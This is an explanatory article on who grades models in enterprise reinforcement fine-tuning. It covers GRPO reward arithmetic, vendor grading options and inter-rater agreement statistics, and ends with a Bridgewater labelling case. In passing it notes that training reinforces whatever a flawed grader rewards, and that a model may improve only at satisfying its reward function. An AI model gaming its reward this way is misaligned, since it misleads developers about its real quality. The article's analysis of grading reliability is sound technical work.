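# Who grades the model in enterprise reinforcement fine-tuning, and how reliable the grades are

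## How a grade changes the model, and who can give it

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts an existing language model to a particular job. The model answers a set of prompts, a grader scores each answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies use RFT where good answers are easier to recognise than to write in advance, for instance to suggest diagnoses from a patient's history or to pick out the passages of case law that matter to a dispute. Supervised fine-tuning, an older method, trains the model on prompts paired with answers the company wants it to reproduce, whereas in RFT the model writes its own answers and the company supplies the grading.

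The reward is the number the algorithm receives for one answer. The grader, which may be a few lines of code, another language model or a person, assigns that number. The algorithm receives no other information about quality, so if a grader gives high scores to long answers, training produces long answers, even if the company wanted something else. A company's results from RFT therefore depend on where the grades come from and how often they are wrong.

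### One training step

According to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's manual for its own service, the platform samples several answers to each prompt in the training set, scores each answer with the grader, and then changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The answers to a prompt differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The platform repeats this cycle through the dataset, several times if necessary, until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

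In OpenAI's worked example, customers send security questions to a fictional company called Copernicus. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "needs review", with a short explanation, based on a written security policy. One training question asks whether Copernicus has had outside security audits or penetration tests (staged break-ins) in the last twelve months. The right answer is "needs review", because the policy mentions compliance with the auditing standard SOC 2 and with European data protection law, but no tests. Suppose the model answers this question four times and gets it right once.

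Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on training models from feedback, reduces the update to a product of two things:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The right-hand factor is the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make the answer more likely. The factor $A$ measures how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the further $A$ is from zero, the larger the update. Most algorithms use the "advantage" for $A$, which is how much better the answer was than average, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it.

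Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. OpenAI mentions only "policy-gradient updates", the family to which GRPO belongs. GRPO compares the answers to one prompt with each other. For answer $i$ in a group of $n$, with reward $r_i$:

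$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread, is 0.433. The correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, dividing by $n-1$, arrives at +1.5 and −0.5. The pattern is the same.) Now let the grader make one mistake and accept the second answer, which is an easy mistake to make, since SOC 2 reports do come from outside auditors:

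| Answer to the audit question | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs review: the policy does not mention audits or tests | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| Yes: SOC 2 compliance proves a recent outside audit | 0 | −0.58 | **1** | **+1** |
| Yes: Copernicus runs penetration tests every year | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| No: Copernicus has had no audits | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

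The unsupported "yes" moves from −0.58 to +1, so training now reinforces it as strongly as the correct answer. Training also reinforces the correct answer less than before. The other two wrong answers move from −0.58 to −1, although the grader gave them the same grades.

The grader can also reject the correct answer. If it rejects the three wrong ones too, all four rewards are zero, so none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If it accepts the wrong SOC 2 answer instead, that answer gets the full +1.73. Over thousands of prompts, such mistakes may partly cancel out if they are random or accumulate if they follow a pattern.

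Under this formula, only score differences within a group affect the update. If a grader scores every answer to a prompt too low by the same amount, it does no harm, because the mean drops by that amount too. But the formula can magnify small differences. Scores of 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. So if a model grader gives one of four equally good answers an extra 0.05, the update is as strong as if that answer had been the only correct one.

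With pass-or-fail grades, if a share $p$ of the answers passes, each passing answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. One pass among four gives +1.73, and one pass among sixteen gives +3.87. Rare successes on hard prompts therefore move the model most, as they should, but a single false pass on a hard prompt moves it just as much as a real success would.

When all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, which explains some of the vendors' entry requirements. OpenAI warns that RFT cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task or one that already gets the maximum score. AWS recommends supervised fine-tuning first if rewards are consistently zero, and suggests that RFT may be unnecessary if they are above 95 per cent.

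OpenAI also asks that tasks be "guess-proof". The reward covers the whole response, including the reasoning the model writes before answering, so a lucky guess reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before it. With only three possible replies to a security question, lucky guesses will be common. OpenAI suggests splitting the categories more finely or requiring an open-ended answer, and the written explanation in the Copernicus task presumably serves that purpose.

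### From a person's judgement to a number

Even a small run needs thousands of grades. AWS advises customers to begin with 100 to 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, eight answers to each and two passes through the data, a run produces 3,200 answers. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The expert can't grade the answers in advance, because each new batch comes from the newly updated model. AWS wants reward functions to finish within seconds.

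This is why people seldom grade the answers themselves during training. Instead, they prepare something in advance that allows grading without them. It may be an answer key, a stored set of reference answers with which a grader compares the model's answers. It may be a rubric, a written list of criteria that a model grader (a language model used as the grader) applies. Or it may be a learned reward model, a separate model trained on many human judgements to predict the score a person would give.

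| Source of feedback | Grades answers live during training? | How its judgement usually reaches the reward |
|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Rarely: too few and too slow | They write the answer key or the rubric, and grade sample answers that guide a model grader |
| Hired labellers | Rarely, for the same reasons | They label records for an answer key, or compare answers to train a learned reward model |
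| Users | No: no user sees the answers produced in training | Their past ratings and edits train a learned reward model, or help to build an answer key |
| Business results | Seldom: results arrive late, and only for the answer that the company acted on | Recorded outcomes become an answer key, or train a learned reward model to predict the outcome |
| Program checks | Yes | Directly: the program compares the answer with an answer key, or runs a test that needs none |
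| Model graders | Yes | Directly: the model applies a rubric, often with an answer key beside it |

Only the graders in the bottom two rows of the table are fast enough to keep up with a training run, and both still depend on people to write the tests, the answer key or the rubric. When a company says it uses "automated grading", its experts have usually done their work earlier, when they had to anticipate answers that no model had yet written.

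The simplest of these arrangements is an answer key with a program that checks for an exact match. Microsoft (2026) illustrates it with a question about the capital of France. In supervised fine-tuning, the training example contains the reply "Paris", and the model learns to produce it. For RFT, the customer moves "Paris" from the conversation to a separate field that only the grader reads, so the model has to arrive at the answer by itself. The program can then grade any number of attempts against one expert's reply without further work from the expert, and it applies that reply the same way each time, even if the reply is wrong.

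Sample data from two vendors shows how much the answer key affects what a model learns. OpenAI's sample data includes the question "Do you have a dedicated security team?", with the reference answer "yes", because Copernicus has one. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* includes the same question with the reference answer "No", on the grounds that an AI has no traditional security team. AWS includes the record only to show the data format, but a company that trained on it would teach its assistant that "you" means the software, and the reward would rise as the assistant learned this.

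An answer key is not enough to grade open-ended answers, so OpenAI uses a model grader for the explanations in the Copernicus task. For the grader's prompt, people wrote a reference explanation for each question, described five levels of quality from 0 to 1, and graded eight sample answers to show how the levels apply. The final reward is half the exact-match score for "yes", "no" or "needs review" and half the model grader's score for the explanation.

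Choices made in that prompt affect every grade. One sample concerns encryption of data in transit, which the policy does not mention. Under that prompt, the answer "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest" scores 0.5 as partially correct. It scores zero on exact match, because the key says "needs review", so its total is 0.25. If the other three answers in the group score zero, GRPO turns 0.25, 0, 0, 0 into +1.73 and −0.58. Although 0.25 seems reasonable for a half-right answer, the model then learns to claim encryption that nobody has confirmed, as strongly as if that answer had scored 1. Partial credit is still useful, and OpenAI recommends it, because it distinguishes between answers that a pass-or-fail grade would treat the same. But whoever writes the scale has to consider which wrong answer should score highest when every answer in a group is wrong.

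People often confuse RFT with an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a learned reward model. In RLHF, people typically compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, developers train a reward model on those choices, and the reward model then scores new answers in much the same loop of sampling and updating. As Lambert describes it, training also uses a frozen copy of the original model to penalise the new one for drifting too far. Commercial RFT services usually skip the reward model, and the customer states the criterion directly, as code or as instructions to a model grader. The two methods also tend to measure different things, since a preference between two answers does not establish that either is correct. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs as RLHF but, as Microsoft notes, needs no reward model. It adjusts the weights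 directly from the preferred and rejected answers, so there is no grading during training. Vendors don't always distinguish these methods by name. Microsoft (2026), announcing wider access to RFT for the model GPT-5, described it as "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which would lead a buyer to expect people to be involved, but in Microsoft's RFT service the reward comes from whatever grader the customer defines.

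### What the commercial services let a customer specify

On all the large platforms, the customer supplies the prompts and defines the reward, and the vendor runs the training. The platforms differ in which models they train, how tightly they restrict the grader, and, by late 2026, whether they accept new customers.

At **OpenAI**, a customer uploads up to 50,000 training examples and a separate test set. Each example can include extra fields for the grader. The customer chooses a grader from the options listed in OpenAI's *Graders*: exact text matches, measures of text similarity, a model grader with the customer's own prompt, Python code, or a weighted combination. The Python code has no network access and must finish within two minutes, so it cannot ask a person to judge an answer or look something up in a live business system. Every human judgement must therefore be in the data or the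 grader before the job starts.

OpenAI is closing this service. On 7 May 2026 it cut off organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job. OpenAI's RFT has probably ended already. It supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and the versions that customers had trained. By November o4-mini was no longer on the company's list of coming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown happened on schedule. The manuals still describe well how such a service works, but a company can no longer base its plans on them.

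**Microsoft Foundry** trains OpenAI models and offers nearly the same graders as OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. It also has an "endpoint grader", in private preview, which sends each answer to a web address the customer chooses and receives a score back. Customers could use it to check answers against internal databases or, in principle, to have an expert score them. Foundry charges for grading and automatically pauses a job once training and grading together have cost $5,000.

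Foundry offers RFT on few models, and the choice is shrinking. In mid-2026 it offered RFT on o4-mini to everyone and on GPT-5 by invitation. Under Microsoft's June schedule, o4-mini was to retire on 16 October 2026, after which only existing customers could train it, until at least 16 April 2027. GPT-5 was due to retire on 6 February 2027. If Microsoft has kept to those dates, a company new to Foundry in December 2026 can train only GPT-5, which requires an invitation and retires about two months later. The likely successor is a broader service that applies reinforcement learning to a company's own data and processes. Microsoft announced it in June as a private preview, available through Microsoft's own engineers (*Frontier Tuning*, 2026).

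Providers also retire the models used as graders. Microsoft's documentation listed GPT-4o and o3-mini as usable for grading, and the company added three versions of GPT-4.1 in April 2026. All five were due to retire by 14 October 2026. A company that wants to repeat last year's training run may therefore need a different grader, which will not necessarily apply the same rubric in the same way.

**Amazon Bedrock.** Bedrock is the only one of these three with no announced end. At launch it could train only Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In February 2026 it added support for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026). By August the supported models were Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, all small compared with the leading models at the time.

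AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* describes two ways for the customer to define the reward. For objective tasks such as writing code, the customer supplies a program, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For subjective tasks such as content moderation, the customer chooses a model hosted on Bedrock as judge and writes its instructions, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Templates exist for both. The customer's program runs on Lambda, AWS's service for running short pieces of code, where it can call outside systems and take up to fifteen minutes, so Bedrock's graders have much more freedom than OpenAI's. The customer can take prompts straight from stored logs of its own traffic instead of collecting them, but the logs don't show what a good answer would have been, so someone still has to judge that.

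AWS advertises an average accuracy gain of 66 per cent over the base models. It does not name the tasks or graders behind the figure, so a buyer cannot tell whether the trained models became better at the work or only at satisfying the reward functions.

**Tinker.** Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, launched Tinker in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December. Tinker works at a lower level than the other services. The customer writes the training loop in Python and calls Tinker to sample answers from an open-weight model and to update its weights. The customer's own code does the grading, so the grader can be anything that returns a number, including a program that waits for a person to click. The customer must also get the rest of the loop right, including the advantage calculation.

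A company that moves from one service to another can take most of its material along. Bedrock accepts training data in OpenAI's chat format, so prompts and answer keys transfer with little work. However, Microsoft warns that if the grader and the data use different field names for the reference answer, the job may score answers wrongly without reporting an error. The model grader is harder to move. Bedrock's built-in judge has to be a model that Bedrock hosts, so a rubric that experts refined against GPT-4o has to be used with a different model. The company then needs to check the new judge's scores against the experts' grades again before training starts.

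## Measuring whether experts agree before training on their judgement

OpenAI advises companies to check, before starting a training job, whether qualified experts agree on the answers. The experts should work independently and see only the instructions and information that the model will get. If their answers differ, the task may be too ambiguous for RFT, and the company should consider revising or reframing it.

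It is easy to overlook that experts can agree because they share information the model doesn't have. Suppose two of Copernicus's security staff both answer "yes" to the audit question because they remember that the company hired penetration testers last spring. The written policy does not mention the tests, so the model can't work out that answer from it.

Disagreement also limits how accurate an answer key can be. If two experts disagree about 20 of 100 answers, and each answer has one right grade, at least one expert is wrong about each of those 20. Together they made at least 20 mistakes, so a key that uses only one expert's grades contains at least 10 on average. Their agreement on the other 80 doesn't show that those grades are right, since both experts may be wrong.

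### Running a pilot

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIJIANBENCH*, a benchmark for AI investment advisers, describe a full procedure for checking agreement. They needed human scores for conversations between an adviser model and a simulated investor, for instance on whether the investor's remarks fitted the state of the account. Their steps would also suit grades that will become a reward:

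1. Draft the instructions, with a scale and example answers, and have specialists in the field correct them.
2. Have two people grade the same pilot answers blind, so that neither sees the other's grades.
3. Calculate their agreement, go through the disagreements and rewrite the instructions that caused them.
4. Repeat the pilot until agreement is stable.
5. Grade the full set, and let specialists settle the remaining disputes.
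6. Have two people who had no part in writing the instructions grade a tenth of the data.

Step 4 works better with new answers, because raters remember the verdict on an answer they have argued about. The agreement figure worth reporting is the one from before step 5, because after that each answer has only one grade. Step 6 tests whether the agreement came from the written instructions or from the original raters' conversations with each other.

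Step 3 takes the most work. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide to automated grading, gives the example of a rubric that requires "playful" design, where one designer looks for creative language and another for bright colours. The rubric has to specify which quality counts. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest asking whether each disagreement came from the task design, a mistake or an ambiguity in the scheme. They also ask whether a clearer instruction would settle it or the task really does depend on personal judgement.

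Raters should know what their grades are for. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same items in two ways, for example whether an outfit matched a description and whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an item broke a rule than that it had the relevant features. Likewise, an expert who thinks a failing grade will get a colleague into trouble may grade more leniently than one who knows the grade will only be used to train a model.

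### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same grade. It is misleading when most answers are good, because two raters who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own pass rate but assigned grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

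Suppose two experts grade 100 answers. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they split on the other 20, with each expert the stricter one in ten cases. Each has therefore passed 80 answers and failed 20. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.68:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

The same raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how many answers are bad:

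| Both pass | Both fail | Split evenly | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the bottom row, the experts never agree that an answer is bad, so a reward based on either expert's failing grades would penalise answers that the other considers good. Even in the middle row, when one expert fails an answer, the other agrees only half the time. Kraus and Kroll, at Cisco, found an extreme case when they compared two automatic filters for controversial questions. The filters gave the same result on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09 because both passed most questions and seldom flagged the same ones.

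A pilot needs enough bad answers, because raters can agree perfectly when every case is the same. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), pairs of researchers read 41 papers and recorded how each had used human raters. The researchers agreed perfectly on whether papers reported their raters' political orientation, but only because no paper did.

Measuring agreement also requires enough answers overall. With 100 answers, a kappa of 0.375 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.62, which ranges from poor to fairly good agreement. With 400 answers, the interval narrows to about 0.25 to 0.50.

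Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. If the grades form a scale, such as the five levels from 0 to 1 in OpenAI's prompt for grading explanations, a weighted kappa is better because it gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. Gong and colleagues used quadratic weights, under which a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

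With more than two raters, Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa if everyone grades everything, and Krippendorff's alpha if each answer goes to only some of the raters. A company whose five experts share the grading, two to an answer, needs alpha. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the worked example, alpha is 1 − 0.200/0.322 = 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also has versions for ordered and numerical scales.

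Buyers of labels should ask which statistic a supplier used. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected when most grades fall in one category. The two experts with a kappa of 0.375 have an AC1 of 0.71, and a supplier could truthfully report either figure.

### How often professionals agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, had experienced people from 44 occupations compare pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement under this scoring, so the chance-corrected figure is at most about 0.42. Vague assignments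 were probably not the main cause of disagreement, since the professionals rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. The result pools lawyers with nurses and engineers, so it doesn't show a law firm how often two lawyers would agree about a contract.

For HealthBench, also from OpenAI in 2025, physicians judged the narrower question of whether a model's answer to a health query met one stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of answers overall, so kappa is roughly 0.37, almost the same as in the worked example. Breaking the work into single yes-or-no criteria did not produce high agreement.

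Gong and colleagues report higher figures in finance. Before anyone settled disputes, weighted kappa was 0.75 for whether the simulated investor's remarks were logical and 0.71 for whether they were realistic. For the adviser's side, it was 0.98 for compliance, 0.97 for accuracy and 0.93 for personalisation. Detailed rules probably helped. Under the rubric, for example, it is a contradiction for an investor to boast of good returns when the account has lost 3% or more over 20 trading days. The scoring may also have raised the figures, because an answer that fails on compliance automatically gets zero for accuracy and personalisation, so raters who agree on the failure also agree on the other two scores.

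Agreement can also vary widely within one task. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write software and check it on screen, two reviewers examined the same 32 records of agents at work. Kappa was 0.94 for whether the agent had edited the code before looking at the relevant behaviour, and 0.24 for whether it had made an implementation error or left the repair incomplete. An average across such questions would hide that the reviewers agreed much less about what went wrong than about what the agent did.

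The choice of pilot answers also affects measured agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern follows from measuring an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, but a weaker effect remained after they corrected for that. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on work from the weakest models, which graders could easily tell from a professional's. A pilot that mixes excellent answers with terrible ones will therefore overstate agreement. The pilot answers should come from the model that the company is going to train. If training works, that model's answers will become harder to tell apart, so the company should expect less agreement on later versions and measure it again.

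Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, even though the task and guidelines stayed the same, mainly because different people rated each batch. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two experienced ones and found stigma in 67% of items, compared with 30% and 25% for the others. All three agreed on only 39% of items. When Gong and colleagues brought in two new raters, agreement on personalisation was 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the original pair, though agreement on accuracy hardly changed. The original pair may have shared an understanding of "personalised" that wasn't in the written rubric. A model grader gets only the written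 rubric, so the new raters' agreement is a better guide to how clear that rubric is.

### Asking the same rater again

Experts disagree for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If a rater is tired or careless, the company can shorten the sessions or replace the rater. If the instructions are unclear, it can rewrite them. If the experts hold different professional opinions, none of these remedies will help, and somebody has to decide what the model should learn.

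One round of grades cannot distinguish these causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for the case where raters choose between two answers, A and B. Suppose the choices on a question divide evenly. Three very different situations could lie behind that:

| What lies behind the even split | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Raters decline to choose, if allowed |
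|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers at random | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | Never |
| Nobody sees a difference, but the form demands a choice | 50% | 50% | Always |

The usual data contain only the "two different raters" column, which is the same in every row. Repeat ratings identify the firm split, and a "no preference" button identifies the forced choice. Saravanan and colleagues also show that the amount of lasting disagreement follows from a subtraction:

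$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

$D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one rater gives a different answer the second time. $\tau$ measures how far the raters' stable leanings differ, from 0 if they all lean the same way to 1 if they are firmly and evenly split. The formula also holds for averages over many questions, so a company can apply it to a whole pilot. If two experts disagree on 20% of answers and each changes their own grade on 6% when grading again, then 14 of the 20 percentage points are lasting disagreement and 6 are inconsistency. If each changes their own grade on 18%, only 2 points are lasting disagreement, and debating standards would achieve little.

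To run the test, a company can include some of the answers raters have already graded, unmarked and in a new order, in a batch a few weeks later. The formula assumes that the two ratings are independent. If raters remember their earlier grades, they will look more consistent than they are, and the company will mistake some of their inconsistency for firm opinion. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated raters.

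Experts can disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), raters checked AI-written descriptions of film scenes for blind viewers and later rechecked 90 of them. Among the more common types of error in Italian, kappa between the two passes ranged from 0.66 for English-sounding wording to 0.19 for missing names, although there were only 26 cases of missing names. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An earlier study had put agreement on such cases at 48%. If the two figures are comparable, most of the disagreement about atypia comes from pathologists' own inconsistency. HealthBench has no repeat ratings, so nobody knows how much of its physicians' disagreement would remain if they rated again.

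Careful raters can be inconsistent too, as the pathologists show. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including a few control items that no reasonable rater could disagree about. A rater who gets those wrong is probably not paying attention. If a rater gets them right and wavers only on borderline cases, they are probably doing the job properly, and the company needs more opinions on those cases.

Raters can also change their standards between the two passes. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored texts for subjectivity, and their scores at first correlated at only 0.09 to 0.24. When two of them rescored 250 of the texts, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more closely than either rater's new scores matched their own old ones. In the formula above, this would give a negative $\tau$, which is impossible if raters' views are stable. A company that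 gets a clearly negative result should suspect that its raters have moved to a new standard together, and discard the older grades. It should also run the repeat test before it revises the instructions, or it will measure the effect of the revision as well.

Repeat ratings cannot separate unclear instructions from real differences of opinion, because an expert who misreads an ambiguous rule will probably misread it the same way next month. To tell the two apart, the company has to clarify the rule and have both experts grade again. If the disagreement disappears, the wording caused it. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes another method, in which raters explain their labels and later judge whether each label and explanation, including their own, makes sense. A label counts as a legitimate reading if at least one rater still stands by their own explanation for it, even if others disagree. Otherwise,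 it counts as an error.

Companies may be too quick to attribute expert disagreement to differences in professional opinion. In part of the HealthBench data, a separate group of physicians had marked which questions lacked information and which were medically uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on how to grade 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something important, such as the patient's age or symptoms. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, nearly the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Adding the missing facts to prompts is one of the easier fixes, but it will not remove most of the disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. The researchers could not account for most of the rest.

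### Whether to resolve disagreement or keep it

Practical guides mostly treat disagreement as a fault in the rubric. Chrome for Developers tells readers to keep revising the rubric until the experts agree on what passes and fails. This makes sense in RFT because the algorithm needs one number for each answer, and a customer who asks the same question twice expects the same reply.

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that forcing raters to agree destroys information. They reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and found that much of the field treats dissenting raters as a source of error. Some paid raters report that clients reject their work, and refuse to pay for it, when they depart from the expected answer, so high agreement may only show that raters have learned what the client wants. Fleisig and colleagues add that the outvoted rater may be the one who knows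 most. If five accountants grade an answer about inheritance tax and only one specialises in it, a majority vote may well discard the best grade.

Agreement is also easy to get by measuring the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined violence on television so precisely that their raters agreed very well, but the definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A company that keeps tightening its rubric to raise kappa can likewise end up with a reward that raters apply consistently but that doesn't match what customers consider quality.

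Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement between raters differently depending on the task. If the answer can be observed, such as how often a name occurs in a document, disagreement is error and the company should remove it. If raters have to draw on their own values or experience, the company should record the spread of opinion. Many tasks lie in between, with rules that can be written down but still leave room for reasonable disagreement.

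In their Cisco study, recording the spread was useful. The researchers asked 80 people who resembled the product's users about 50 questions on which the two filters had disagreed. Alpha was only 0.21, so one person's answer was little help in predicting another's. But each question had about 16 ratings, and the averages showed that most people considered most of the questions matters of opinion or values. The researchers therefore chose the stricter filter.

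For most enterprise tasks, the case for resolving disagreement is stronger, because much of what the experts dispute is for the company to decide. Whether a SOC 2 report counts as an outside audit, for example, is a policy choice, and once Copernicus has made it, the experts can apply it without giving up their own opinions. Keeping disagreement makes more sense where the model has to satisfy people who differ, as with tone or offensiveness, because the company cannot decide what its users find offensive. Keeping it still makes careless grades harder to find and remove, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge, because any dissenting grade may be a legitimate view.

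### Options for answers that remain in dispute

To produce an **adjudicated label**, the raters discuss each dispute until they agree, or a further expert settles it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tried discussion first and brought in a third person only when it failed. They put the total labelling cost at about €6,300 for 72 rating tasks with up to 26 facts each, or nearly €90 a task.

The adjudicator should not know which grade came first. In *CUA-SWE*, adjudication covered 110 differing entries and changed the main reviewer's version in only 17. The main reviewer may usually have been right, but the adjudicator may also have favoured the existing answer, as people tend to do. The company can rule out this bias by showing the adjudicator the two grades unlabelled and in random order.

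*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) mentions a harsher alternative, rejecting the work of unreliable raters. This helps if a few raters cause most of the disagreement, but in HealthBench, removing the grades of the seven most erratic physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

If experts agree on some parts of a judgement but not others, the company can split the task, rewarding the agreed parts and leaving out the rest. For the software agents in *CUA-SWE*, it could reward an agent for looking before it edits and leave out the reviewers' diagnoses of what went wrong. A coarser question may also help. The raters who looked for unstated premises and conclusions agreed more on whether something was missing than on whether it was a premise or a conclusion. But coarser categories are easier to guess, so a company that merges categories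 to increase agreement should check how often the untrained model gets the right answer by luck.

**Dropping the item** takes the least work and does little harm if disputes are few. If there are many, it removes most of the borderline cases, and the model gets no training on the questions its users may find hardest. The company should at least keep the dropped items in a separate test set to see how the trained model handles them. Copernicus has a better option because its model can answer "needs review", which may well be the right answer when careful experts can't agree from the written policy.

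A company can reward each answer in proportion to the experts' votes for it. If three of five experts answer "needs review" to the audit question and two answer "yes", those answers earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and "no" earns zero. This method needs several experts for each question. If individual experts agree with one another at a kappa of 0.375, the standard formula for averaging raters gives a reliability of about 0.55 for the average of two experts and about 0.75 for the average of five.

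Proportional rewards preserve less of the disagreement than one might expect. Suppose the model answers "needs review" once and "yes" three times, earning rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. GRPO converts these to advantages of +1.73 for "needs review" and −0.58 for each "yes", the same as it would for a majority vote's rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The two methods differ only when the group contains a third kind of answer. If one "yes" becomes a "no", proportional rewards give the remaining two "yes" answers +0.23 each and the "no" −1.61, while a majority vote gives all three −0.58.

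In the long run the model still learns to answer "needs review" every time, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. It does not learn to give each answer as often as the experts do, or to mention that they disagreed. If the company wants users to know about the disagreement, it has to reward answers that explain both positions.

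## Buying labels and having experts correct them

Even when a company's experts agree on what a good answer is, someone has to apply their standard to every record in the answer key. Many companies buy this work from a vendor, whose labellers cost less than the experts and usually know less about the subject. The hedge fund Bridgewater bought labels this way and found that many were wrong. It then used a model to choose which labels its own investors should review and correct. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a June 2026 report by Bridgewater's AI group, describes the project.

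### The Bridgewater project

Bridgewater's investors receive more news, research and email than they can read, and the company wanted a model to pick out what mattered. Three of the model's six tasks were about relevance: whether a news article mattered to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signalled where interest rates were heading, and whether a research document helped answer an investor's question. The other three were about boilerplate: finding where it began in a document, finding where it began in an email, and telling purely recurring reports from those that also contained new analysis.

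Investors find these decisions easy but struggle to explain them. For example, they considered an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant but one about shares falling after he threatened China with tariffs relevant, although both combine geopolitics and finance. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT matched the investors' labels only about half the time when the prompt just stated each task. Better prompts, with instructions written by experts, raised agreement to about 75%. One of the experts' suggestions was to sort news into three groups instead of two, so that a small company's stock market listing could count as relevant but uninteresting. The investors wanted at least 80% agreement before they would rely on a model.

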